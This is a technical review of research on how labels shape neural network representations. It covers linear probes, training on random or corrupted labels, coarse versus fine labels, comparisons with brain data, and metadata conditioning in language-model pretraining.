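Training on a label could reshape a layer by strengthening the features that predict the label, weakening other features, or both. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* using artificial pictures whose features they controlled. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained each network to name the shape, colour or texture, then used linear probes to read all three from its upper layers.

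Before any training, a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's final convolutional layer, and could read shape and texture better than chance. Training the network to classify one of these features made that feature easier to read, unless the probe could already read it perfectly. The other two became harder to read than in the untrained network, but probes still identified them better than chance, so a network trained to name shapes suppressed colour without removing it completely.

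Training can also favour one feature over another when both predict the label. When colour and shape both predicted it perfectly, probes could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape less well. In two of the layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. Similarly, the networks favoured shape over texture. In both cases, the favoured feature was easier to read from the untrained network.

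One possible reason is that the gradient shrinks once the network can name every picture from its colour. *p* − *y* is then close to zero, which leaves little signal to strengthen the network's response to shape. The labels fit both features equally well, so they can't explain the preference for colour by themselves.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on lists of binary numbers with one easy feature and one hard one. The hard feature, which required combining several inputs, matched the label 90 per cent of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80 per cent of the time, the network still relied more on the easy one. Training on a label can therefore strengthen a feature that only tends to accompany the category, at the expense of one that predicts it better.

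The researchers also compared how whole networks represented the three-feature pictures. Networks trained to name different features were more similar to an untrained network than to one another. The choice of label had a large effect, but the trained networks also kept much of their initial structure.

### Subclasses inside a collapsed class

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) later tested whether a network's features preserve differences between real photographs that the labels don't record. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs whose members had little in common, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a residual network, ResNet-18, on the five labels until its features showed the usual signs of collapse. If the labels alone determined the features, those of aeroplanes and dogs should have become indistinguishable.

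Each of the five groups still contained two clusters, which largely matched the original classes. To measure how closely they matched, Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each group in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting clusters and matched the clusters to the original classes in whichever way gave the best score. The classifier identified the ten classes in new photographs with more than 93 per cent accuracy, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still present after 1,000 passes through the data.

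A probe can separate the subclasses within a class even when the class has collapsed by the usual measure, which compares the variance within classes to the variance between them. Suppose the class means lie at a distance of 1 from their centre, and one class contains aeroplanes and dogs, whose clusters are centred 0.01 to either side of the class mean. If the points in each cluster vary along the line between the clusters with a standard deviation of 0.002, the variance within the class is only about 0.0001 of the variance between classes, so the class counts as collapsed. But the centre of each cluster is five standard deviations from the midpoint, so a probe can separate the two almost perfectly.

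A difference this small would barely change the network's five output scores. The subclass information is easy to decode at this layer, but the classifier probably makes little use of it there. The subclass information may also lie along different directions from those that separate the five labels. If so, erasing the labels would leave the distinction between aeroplanes and dogs largely intact, and the labels would be less fully integrated than the signs of collapse suggest.

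The order of learning indicates that the images, as well as the labels, shaped the representation. The ten original classes formed separate clusters early in training, before the features drew together into five groups. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each class in two to make 20 labels. Again, the features first formed ten clusters, and the similarity between the two halves of each original class was still partly visible at the end of training.

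Pairing aeroplanes with dogs is an unusually favourable test for finding distinct subclasses. The two have so little in common that a network may need separate ways of recognising them, even when they share a label. When the researchers trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the subclasses were less distinct. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses and trains, and crabs and lobsters overlapped. Random groups of the same classes produced much clearer subclusters.

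*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) found the same contrast with another set of image categories. Subclasses were much easier to recover when a labelled class combined unrelated things than when it followed a natural hierarchy. Vision transformers also preserved the subclasses less clearly than residual networks did. Yang and colleagues found subclass clusters in two types of network with shortcut connections between layers, but not in VGG, an older design without them.

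Most everyday names refer to classes that are more like the natural groups than like a class containing both aeroplanes and dogs. Breeds of dog look much more alike than aeroplanes and dogs do, so training with the single label "dog" may preserve less of the difference between a poodle and a bulldog than the 93 per cent figure suggests.

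## Training on random and wrong labels

Things labelled "dog" usually look alike already, which makes it hard to separate what a network learns from the label from what it learns from the photographs. Researchers can separate the two by assigning labels at random. The photographs labelled "dog" then have nothing in common except the label, so a network can learn the labels only by associating each photograph with its label individually, without a shared concept. On new photographs, it should do no better than chance.

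Most experiments randomise only some of the labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced each label with probability *p* by one drawn at random from all *K* classes. The draw can return the original label, so the expected share of wrong labels is *p* − *p*/*K*. With ten classes and *p* = 0.8, 72 per cent of the labels are wrong. Even these labels contain a lot of information about the true categories, because 28 per cent of dogs, for example, are still labelled "dog", while each of the nine wrong labels goes to only 8 per cent of them.

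### Fitting arbitrary labels

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. In one of Ketha and Ramaswamy's examples, a network with four hidden layers learned random labels for all 60,000 training digits in MNIST. It then classified 9.8 per cent of new digits correctly, which is about chance for ten classes. But a small convolutional network fitted only 39.7 per cent of the random labels on CIFAR-10.

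When only some labels are random, networks tend to learn the correct ones first. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, randomised half the labels in a collection of texture photographs and found that their network fitted the intact labels sooner. Accuracy on new images therefore usually rises early in training, then falls as the network memorises the wrong labels.

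Training on entirely random labels can still leave useful structure in a network's early layers. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved that the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions as the inputs, called the inputs' principal components. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the starting weights favour any direction in the input, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs. The researchers also found that the directions matched closely in networks trained on real photographs.

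This structure can speed up later learning. In one experiment, a network first learned random labels for 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. It then learned the labels of 25,000 other photographs faster than a new network did, whether those labels were real or random. Maennel and colleagues also computed starting weights for three layers from the statistics of the photographs, without using labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, a network with these weights classified 40 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 31 per cent for a network with ordinary starting weights. Copying three layers from a network trained on random labels gave the same benefit, so the useful structure probably came from the photographs.

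With other settings, training on random labels slowed later learning. Maennel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the later layers, where many units stopped responding when the new task began. Graziani and colleagues used linear probes to estimate the area of a handwritten digit from each of six hidden layers. Training on wrong labels made no difference to the estimates from the first layer, but made estimates from deeper layers increasingly less accurate.

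### True categories in networks that memorised wrong labels

A network that has memorised wrong labels gives poor answers about new images, but its hidden layers may still separate the true categories. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this in networks trained on five image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their journal version appeared in 2026. They built a probe for each layer in three steps:

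1. Collect the layer's activation vectors for all training images with a given label, whether the label is right or wrong.
2. Find the perpendicular directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation in those vectors around zero. Together, these directions form the label's subspace.
3. Assign a new image to the label whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activation vector.

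If *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are vectors of length 1 along a label's directions, the probe chooses the label with the largest value of

(*h* · *p*₁)² + … + (*h* · *p*ₖ)².

The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network. The researchers also built a second version of the probe with the true labels. The table shows the percentage of new images that each method classified correctly after training with *p* = 0.8. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on correct labels.

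| Network and images | Network's own output | Probe built with corrupted labels | Probe built with true labels | Network trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers, MNIST | 32.1 | 83.4 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 25.6 | 73.9 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 65.8 | 80.0 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 36.8 |

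At corruption levels from 20 to 80 per cent, the probe built with corrupted labels beat the network's own output in every case except ResNet-18 at 20 per cent. For each network, the researchers used the layer with the highest accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours the probe.

When all the labels were random, a probe built with them could learn nothing about the true categories, and Ketha and Ramaswamy do not claim any gain from it. A probe built with the true labels still identified 95 per cent of new digits from the last hidden layer of the MNIST network. Such a probe reached 69 per cent in one layer for Fashion-MNIST, but only 4 per cent for CIFAR-100, where chance is 1 per cent.

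Some of these results have little to do with training. At all but the lowest corruption levels, the probe was more accurate on an untrained network than the trained network's own output was. At 80 per cent corruption on MNIST, the probe was also more accurate on the untrained network than on the trained one, so the 83.4 per cent in the table isn't evidence that training improved the hidden layers. MNIST digits are simple enough that random weights preserve much of the difference between them.

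A second paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), gives better evidence that training contributed. Its linear probe represents each class by a single direction. At its best layer, the probe did better on the trained network than on an untrained one in every comparison except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80 per cent corruption.

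The same paper tracked the networks through training. In most of them, the original probe's accuracy rose with the network's own accuracy early on. Later, as the network memorised the wrong labels, its own accuracy fell steeply. The probe's accuracy in the best layers fell less and settled at a higher level, so memorising the wrong labels had not destroyed most of what the hidden layers had learned.

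### Comparing clean and noisy training by information imbalance

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared representations without using a probe. Their measure, called information imbalance, tests whether images that are close together in one representation are also close together in another. For each of *N* images, it finds the nearest neighbour in representation A, then ranks that neighbour by its distance from the image in representation B, counting from zero:

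Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/*N*) × average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A.

Suppose there are 2,000 images. If the neighbours from A have an average rank of 20 in B, Δ is 0.02, and A predicts B well. If the two representations are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and Δ is about 1.

The measure can depend on the direction of comparison. If A encodes shape and colour but B encodes only colour, neighbours in A will also be close in B, but neighbours in B may have different shapes and so be far apart in A. Δ(A → B) is then smaller than Δ(B → A), and A counts as the more informative representation.

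Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and deeper convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying their width. They then compared the last hidden layers of networks trained with and without label noise. The results depended on the network's size:

- In networks with fewer parameters than training examples, noisy labels produced slightly *more* informative representations. The researchers suggest that noise helps training avoid poor solutions in small networks.
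- In larger networks, which had enough parameters to fit the wrong labels, clean labels produced the more informative representations.
- In very large networks, the difference almost disappeared, and the clean and noisy representations predicted each other well.

When two very large networks learned the same noisy labels from different starting weights, their hidden layers were nearly equivalent, but their output scores for the ten classes were not. The hidden layer also predicted the scores less well when the labels were noisy. The researchers conclude that label noise mainly affects the final step, from the hidden layer to the scores.

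In very wide networks, noisy and clean training may produce similar hidden layers partly because neither changes the hidden layer very much. A sufficiently wide layer with fixed random weights already allows a classifier to learn almost any task, so the layer may need little training. In a further experiment on MNIST, as networks trained on clean labels grew larger, their representations came close to those of such random layers.

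Training on entirely random labels damaged the hidden representation in this experiment. In networks with about 20 or 30 parameters for each training example, the representations learned from random labels became less informative than random layers as the networks and training sets grew. A classifier for the true digits was also consistently less accurate with these representations than with random layers, though the gap shrank as the networks became more heavily overparameterised.

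### Whether the wrong labels are stored apart

If the true categories survive in the hidden layers, the network may store the wrong labels elsewhere, perhaps only in its final weights. In their 2026 paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced those weights with the class directions from their linear probe. In most of the networks, accuracy on new images rose without further training. Where they also measured the network's agreement with the corrupted training labels, it usually fell to about the share of labels that were correct, as it would if the network named the true category and ignored the wrong labels.

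However, the replacement left the hidden layers unchanged, so it is as easy a test as cutting the connections to the name units in Westermann and Mareschal's network. It also did not improve ResNet-18, where probes of the later layers separated the true categories no better than the network's own output did.

The surviving structure is also weak evidence of separate storage because it has other sources. At 80 per cent corruption, the correct label is still the most common one in each of ten classes, so the network can learn the categories from the labels. The images also supply structure, as the untrained networks and Maennel and colleagues' label-free starting weights show. Labels could therefore reorganise a hidden layer considerably without removing all the structure that came from the images and the correct labels.

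Random labels probably reorganise the last hidden layer. In the MNIST network that learned 60,000 random labels, this layer has 2,048 units, and the final step only takes weighted sums of their activity. A linear classifier with that many inputs can usually fit arbitrary two-way labels for only about 4,100 examples. The limit is higher with ten labels, but still far below 60,000. The earlier layers must therefore have arranged the training digits to suit their random labels. A probe also identified 95 per cent of new digits from this same layer, so the layer contains information about both the random labels and the true categories.

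Tests on new images can easily miss the wrong labels, because the network never learned a wrong label for those images. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used their probe to relabel the training images. For the MNIST network at 80 per cent corruption, the probe built with corrupted labels corrected only 7.75 per cent of the wrong labels, although it could classify most new digits. For a convolutional network trained on the same digits, the probe corrected 72 per cent. The first network's hidden activity for a training digit may carry the digit's wrong label, but the probe could also have memorised these labels itself, because the researchers built it with the same digits.

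A stronger test would erase the wrong-label information from the network's hidden activity on the training images and measure whether the true categories become harder to use. This test would work best on networks trained on entirely random labels, because erasing partly correct labels could also remove some information about the true categories.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to arbitrary labels. A random label has no visual category to share a representation with, so the network has to associate it with individual images. With an ordinary label such as "dog", the network can strengthen features that many photographs share. The experiments with random labels establish that networks can learn labels by association, but not that they learn meaningful labels the same way.

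## The same images learned with coarse labels, fine labels, captions or none

Ordinary labels, unlike random ones, usually group photographs that already look alike. Researchers can test what such labels add by training copies of one network on the same photographs and changing only the labels. For a given photograph, one copy might get the label "dog", a second "poodle", a third a caption and a fourth no label.

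Few experiments change only the labels, but Mehta and Bonner's comes close. They trained hundreds of networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs, and within each network design they changed only the labels and the number of outputs. They trained their main networks three times from different random weights to see how much the results varied by chance.

### Comparing two arrangements of images

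Representational similarity analysis (RSA), like the measure of shaping, compares the distances between images instead of individual units, so it can also compare a network with a brain or with human judgments.

Suppose a layer of three units responds to photographs of a dog, a cat and a truck with the activation vectors

dog (3, 2, 1), cat (2, 3, 1), truck (1, 2, 3).

The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. Subtracting the average of 2 from each entry leaves (1, 0, −1) for the dog, (0, 1, −1) for the cat and (−1, 0, 1) for the truck. The correlation between dog and cat is 1/2, so their distance is 0.5. The distance from dog to truck is 2, and from cat to truck 1.5.

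Suppose people rate how different the same three things are, giving 1 for dog and cat, 9 for dog and truck, and 8 for cat and truck. These ratings differ from the network's distances but have the same order, so the rank correlation between them is 1. If a second network responds to the cat with (1, 3, 2) and to the other two as before, its distances for the same pairs are 1.5, 2 and 0.5. The cat is then nearer to the truck than to the dog, and the rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.5.

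Three distances are too few for a real test. Mehta and Bonner compared their networks with human judgments of 1,484 objects, which form about 1.1 million pairs.

An RSA score measures how closely a network's arrangement of the images matches that of people or brains. Two networks can have equal scores and still arrange the images differently, so equal scores don't prove that the labels made no difference. A high score also can't show whether a label is integrated or only associated, because RSA doesn't involve removing anything from the network.

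### Training on 2 to 64 classes

Mehta and Bonner needed sets of labels that differed only in how finely they divided the photographs. They recorded the activation vector of a pretrained network, such as CLIP, for every photograph. They then found the principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most. CLIP's first component has natural objects at one end and manufactured ones at the other.

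Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes. Splitting all of them again at the median of the second gives four, and *n* splits give 2ⁿ. With three splits, a photograph above the median on the first and third components but below it on the second has the code 101, which is binary for 5, so its label is class 5 of the classes numbered 0 to 7. Such a label carries at most three bits, compared with about ten for a label from 1,000 categories.

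Networks starting from random weights learned to predict 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes. The baseline was the same network trained on ImageNet's original 1,000 categories.

The researchers compared the networks with brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes and with electrode recordings from two macaques. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the brain data from the later stages of the visual system at least as well as the baseline did. Training made little difference in the earliest stages, and an untrained network best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex.

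The networks differed more clearly in how well they matched human judgments of similarity, which came from about 12,000 people who made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures. A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP agreed with these judgments better than the baseline did for 82 per cent of objects. It also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP itself, although the researchers didn't test those differences statistically. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs scored higher than the baseline trained on a hundred times as many.

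The odd-one-out task may favour such networks. Among three objects chosen from a large collection, the odd one often belongs to a different broad kind, such as a vehicle beside two animals, so a network that separates broad kinds will do well. Mehta and Bonner also found an advantage in each of ten categories, including animals and food. But each object's score included its distances to objects of every other kind, so this result doesn't show that the network's distances between animals, for example, are more human-like.

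The researchers tested whether coarse training had only discarded the finer details of the 1,000-class representation by reducing both networks' representations to their first few principal components. If the coarse network had just kept the fine network's main directions, the two reduced representations should have matched the human data about equally well. With three or more components, however, the coarse network matched better. They made this comparison at the layer that suited the coarse network best, and it doesn't rule out that the coarse network kept some other selection of the fine network's directions.

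A different analysis suggests that the two kinds of network contain much of the same information. When the researchers let a linear model reweight each network's features to predict the brain scans, the coarse networks lost their advantage. Those trained with eight classes came close to the baseline, and those trained with 32 matched it. The labels seem to have changed how much each feature contributed to the distances between images more than they changed which features a linear model could use.

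The choice of classes also matters. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same median cuts to raw pixels, the classes reflected simple properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

The successful labels came from CLIP, which had learned from captions. Each label carried only three bits, but those captions had influenced how the images were divided into classes. The researchers therefore made another eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these matched the baseline on the brain scans and beat it on the human judgments, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's classes. The result doesn't depend on a pretrained network, but the handmade classes still contain human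 knowledge about which distinctions matter.

The baseline and coarse networks differed only in their labels, so this experiment is strong evidence that the choice of labels shapes a representation. It is much weaker evidence on whether a network needs labels at all, because the label-free models in the comparison were already trained, with different designs and training data.

### Earlier experiments with broader names

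ImageNet's categories are often finer than everyday names. More than a tenth of its photographs show dogs, which are labelled by breed and never just "dog". Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* that a child hears both "dog" and "Dalmatian" for the same animal. They compared a network trained on the 1,000 fine categories with one trained on 308 everyday names for the same things.

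Dogs formed several separate clusters in the network trained with fine labels but only one in the network trained with coarse labels, as expected when all dogs share a label. The coarse-label network also separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels named that division. Its representation explained 57 per cent of the variance in people's similarity ratings of 120 images, compared with 38 per cent for the fine-label network.

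The order of training also mattered. When Peterson and colleagues retrained the last block of the fine-label network on everyday names, its figure rose to 57 per cent. Retraining the other network on fine labels lowered its figure to 41 per cent. Retraining on new labels could therefore rearrange the last hidden layer without changing most of the network.

This comparison was less well controlled than Mehta and Bonner's. The researchers downloaded the network with fine labels and trained the other themselves, so the two may have differed in more than their labels. They note that an earlier network, trained only on fine labels, explained human ratings about as well as their network with everyday names. The gap between 38 and 57 per cent may therefore partly reflect the particular fine-label network they used.

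Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, tested training with broader names, like "furniture" for chairs and tables. Networks trained first on these names and then on everyday ones predicted both brain scans and similarity judgments better than networks trained under the other schemes they compared. Mehta and Bonner's result extends this line of work to classes without names.

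### Category structure in networks without labels

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compared models with the human inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps us recognise objects. The 2014 paper reports a correlation of 0.24 for a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and 0.17 for the best model without such training. The difference can't be credited to the labels alone, because the labelled network was also the only one that had learned from so many photographs, and its design differed from the others.

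Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, made a closer comparison. They trained one ResNet-18 on labels and another by contrastive learning, a self-supervised method that derives its training signal from the data themselves. The method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Training then pulls the activation vectors of the two copies together and pushes those of different photographs apart. It uses no category names and treats photographs of two different dogs as different things.

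Both networks learned from 50 of the categories in CIFAR-100, and the researchers tested them on the other 50. For each new category, they averaged the activation vectors of ten examples. Then, for every pair of categories, they assigned further photographs to the nearer of the two averages and treated frequent errors as a sign that the network represented the two categories as similar. They used these errors to group the 50 categories into ten clusters and compared the clusters with ten broad groups that people had defined, such as large carnivores.

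The clusters matched the human groups about equally well in both networks. The network without labels had a clear cluster for reptiles, which the labelled one lacked. On ten other categories, the errors of the network without labels correlated with those of human participants at about 0.8 to 0.9 in every layer. The labelled network's correlations were lower in the early layers but similar in the later ones.

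In this experiment, the labels had more effect on how deep in the network category structure appeared than on how much of it the network eventually had. But Kataoka and colleagues used only fine labels, so neither network was trained to separate the broad groups. The result therefore doesn't show that a network trained without labels would match one trained on the broad groups.

Human choices also guided the other network. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures that people selected by category, usually with one object in each. From the altered copies, the network learns that position and colour matter little to what a thing is, which helps it recognise objects. These choices affected what the network learned, but nobody told it that a lion and a tiger belong together.

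### Written words inside the photographs

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) went beyond categories of objects to the meanings of words. They tested whether DINOv3, a family of vision transformers Meta trained on images without captions or category labels, represented words with related meanings as similar when the words appeared as pictures of text.

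The researchers printed 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on 96 photographs. For each word, they made a control picture with the letters scrambled into a texture, and subtracted its activation vector from that of the picture with the readable word. They averaged the differences over the photographs, then subtracted the average for all words, which left a direction in activation space for each word.

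They then looked at each word's ten nearest neighbours. The table gives percentages for the two largest DINOv3 models, a version of CLIP (which learned from captions), a model trained on text, and a vision transformer with random weights. The first two rows show how often the right word was among the ten neighbours. The last two show the share of neighbours that belonged to the same group.

| | DINOv3-H | DINOv3-7B | CLIP | Text model | Untrained |
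|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 60 | 60 | 55 | 97 | 2 |
| Synonym | 6 | 10 | 20 | 74 | 1 |
| Brands from the same industry | 35 | 33 | 34 | 74 | 18 |
| Nouns from the same category | 27 | 31 | 30 | 71 | 18 |

Spelling can't explain the high score for capitals, since "germany" and "berlin" look nothing alike. A third DINOv3 model showed a weaker form of this ability, but eight other models trained only on images did no better than the untrained one.

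In the two largest models, a word's direction also pointed partly towards photographs of the thing it names. For DINOv3-H, the average cosine between the word's direction and the object's was 0.23, about the same as for CLIP. For more than half of 200 names, the nearest of 1,000 image categories was the right one. By the earlier formula for erasing a direction, removing the word's direction would leave about 97 per cent of the length of the object's direction. The model's codes for the written name and the object therefore overlap, but most of the object's code seems to be separate.

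These models were trained without target labels, but their training pictures contained a lot of writing. Gjølbye and colleagues note that DINOv3's pictures came mainly from public Instagram posts, where words can appear on signs, on packaging and in added text. If a photograph shows a tiger behind a sign that reads "tiger", the word is closer to an input label, in the terms used here, than to no label. The experiment shows that a network can connect names with things without being trained to produce the names, but it doesn't show that a network could do so without any exposure to those names.

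The researchers also trained ten of the models further to match photographs with captions, using only photographs in which they had detected no text. With four printed images of each word, the share of synonyms that DINOv3-H found rose from about 2 to 11 per cent. The other nine models changed little. The captions may have strengthened relations between words that DINOv3-H had already learned, but the researchers point out that the captions may have taught it new relations. The same training made DINOv3-H worse at finding capitals.

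### Species names and descriptions of birds

Captions differ from category names in content as well as form. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared the two kinds of training on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They started with two identical vision transformers and trained one to name the species. They trained the other to give a language model the information it needed to write captions. The captions described details such as a bird's black crown and black beak but didn't mention its species. They then trained both networks to name the species under the same settings.

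The final accuracies were close, at 85.7 per cent for the network that had only learned names and 84.7 for the one that had started with captions. The researchers used saliency maps to estimate how much each patch of a picture influenced the answer. By one of their two methods, 69 per cent of the influence came from the background in the first network and 61 per cent in the second. The second network also gave slightly more weight to parts such as the beak and wings. Its confidence fell faster when the researchers covered the patches the maps marked as important.

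The background result held with a second method, with a larger network and with photographs of cats and dogs. Earlier training on captions therefore had an effect that didn't show up in the final accuracy. Kibria and Lafond interpret it as a difference in how the networks' representations are organised, but their measurements support a narrower claim, because a saliency map estimates which patches influence an answer, not how the network represents birds relative to one another. Both networks also started with weights from ImageNet training, so neither had learned its visual features without labels.

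It's also unclear whether language itself made the difference. The bird captions described visible parts and left out the background, so training on them favored features of the beak and crown. A list of labels such as "black crown" and "black beak" might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would need to train a third network on such a list.

### Language-trained networks and damaged brains

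Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, used three networks of the same design to study whether language affects human vision: CLIP's image network, a classifier trained on category names, and MoCo, which was trained by contrastive learning without labels. They measured how well each network matched activity in the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, after removing what other networks could already explain.

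CLIP added something to the other two in all four sets of brain scans, which included scans of deaf people who use sign language. Its added contribution was stronger on the left side of the brain, where most people process language. The classifier added something to MoCo in three of the four sets, with no consistent difference between the left and right sides.

CLIP had learned from a much larger and different collection of images, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of captions. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP's advantage shrank when the two models had the same training images. They also point out that language records relations that exist outside it. A hammer and a hand go together both in sentences and when someone uses a hammer. A network could learn such a relation from captions and match a brain that had learned it by sight.

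The researchers therefore examined 33 people whose strokes had spared the visual cortex but affected some of its connections. The patients saw grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is typically red. The researchers focused on measuring the condition of the nerve fibres that link the left visual cortex to the left angular gyrus, a region involved in language.

In patients whose fibres were in better condition, CLIP's own contribution to explaining the visual cortex was larger (*r* = 0.41) and MoCo's was smaller (*r* = −0.50). The corresponding fibres on the right side showed no such relation, and the researchers controlled for the total size of each patient's lesions. Both facts make it less likely that general damage explains the result.

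The result suggests that part of language's effect on the visual cortex depends on this connection still working. If language had shaped the visual cortex only in the past, damage to the connection should have left CLIP's match unchanged. A network with test-time dependence similarly changes its activity when its input label is missing. Such damage is the closest human equivalent to silencing the language areas of a simulated brain after training. But the scans were taken about three months after the damage, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the visual cortex may have reorganised itself in that time.

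The samples are also small. With 33 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.41 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.66, and 14 pictures form only 91 pairs. The researchers tested fibres to six language regions and found the relation for one. The damage wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the patients could have contributed. The experiment supports an influence of language on human vision, but it can't show whether the word "apple" has become part of the visual concept of an apple.

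### Creating categories or sharpening them

For familiar visual categories, the evidence suggests that labels sharpen categories a network would have found in the photographs anyway, rather than create them. Kataoka and colleagues' network grouped unseen categories much as people do without being given any category names. Peterson and colleagues' network separated natural from artificial things, although its labels named only narrower groups. The clearest early evidence that labels were necessary came from a comparison in which the labelled network also had a different design and was trained on far more photographs.

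Still, it isn't enough for a grouping to be present in the data. Photographs also differ in brightness, but networks trained on Mehta and Bonner's pixel-based labels were less like the higher visual areas than untrained networks were. Photographs can be grouped in many ways, and training on labels strengthens some groupings at the expense of others. A network that learns 1,000 categories has to separate a poodle from a bulldog. With only eight categories it doesn't have to, so the difference between animals and vehicles accounts for more of the distance between its images.

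Labels can also group things that don't look alike in the photographs. The network that learned one label for both aeroplanes and dogs drew their features together, as the gradient for a shared target requires, but kept them as two clusters within the group. Labels for most everyday objects add much less grouping of this kind, because the things they name already look alike. Names for things that look different, such as "tool" or "toy", probably fall somewhere in between.

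How much ordinary labels sharpen a category remains uncertain, because no single experiment here includes all the necessary networks. Mehta and Bonner varied the labels but had no matching network trained without them. Kataoka and colleagues had one, but tried only one set of labels. Researchers could train three networks of the same design on the same photographs, one with no labels, one with eight classes and one with 1,000, and compare their distances directly instead of through human judgments.

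## Labels given in the input during training and removed at test time

The networks trained on coarse labels, fine labels or captions used them only as targets. A language model can also receive a label as input during training, such as a web page's address placed before the page's text. This is called metadata conditioning. In the toy autoencoders, removing a name from the input made the network worse at reproducing the toy's appearance. After training, language models usually run without the label, because few people begin a prompt with a web address.

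### Two ways to prepare a model for missing labels

Gao and colleagues trained a model with a web domain before every document, and it did badly without one. Two of the ten tasks account for about three quarters of the fall in its average. Its score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2 on commonsense questions and from 42.7 to 28.8 on hard science questions. It lost between one and about five points on seven other tasks and gained on the last. This unevenness also fits the view that the model was simply unused to text without a domain.

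Their remedy, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), puts the domain in front of every document for the first 90 per cent of training and leaves it out for the rest. The alternative is label dropout, which withholds the label from some documents throughout training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used it in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, mixing 90 per cent labelled documents with 10 per cent unlabelled ones. One advantage of label dropout is that the model can handle unlabelled text at any point in training, not only at the end.

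Gao and colleagues tried both schedules. The even mixture averaged 56.4 over the ten tasks and MeCo 56.7, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Extending the final phase to 20 per cent gave 56.8, and 30 per cent gave 56.2. They trained each model once, so these differences between schedules may be due to chance.

After training on unlabelled text for the last tenth of the run, the MeCo model could work without a web address but could still make use of one. When Gao and colleagues put an invented but suitable address before each task, the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8.

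*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters, that read each training text after a line giving its type, language, subject and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the model was also trained to predict this line, which made it a target label as well as an input label. After that, StepFun left the line out of the training error. The paper's account of the method doesn't compare the model with one trained without the line, so we can't tell from the model's performance what the labels contributed.

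### Artificial text with five hidden choices

Higuchi and colleagues generated artificial texts for *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished text contains between 32 and 243 symbols.

For each of five rounds, the researchers wrote two sets of rules and chose one at random, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A text's labels record which set was chosen in each round, so the five labels together identify its grammar.

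The researchers trained 12-layer transformers to predict the next symbol. Before each text were five positions, each containing a label or a blank. The researchers trained one model without labels and the others with the first label, the first three or all five. The models trained with labels had them on only half of their training texts, and had five blanks before the other half. All the models had therefore been trained with blanks before the researchers tested them without labels.

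To find out what the models could infer from the text, the researchers trained linear probes at different positions. Each probe predicted one label from the average activation vector of five neighbouring symbols. The researchers counted a set of predictions as correct only if every label up to a given round was right, so chance accuracy was one in eight for three labels and one in 32 for five.

After five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five labels did no better than chance and clearly worse than probes on the model trained without labels. Most of this gap had closed by 50 or 100 symbols. The results were similar in all four layers the researchers examined.

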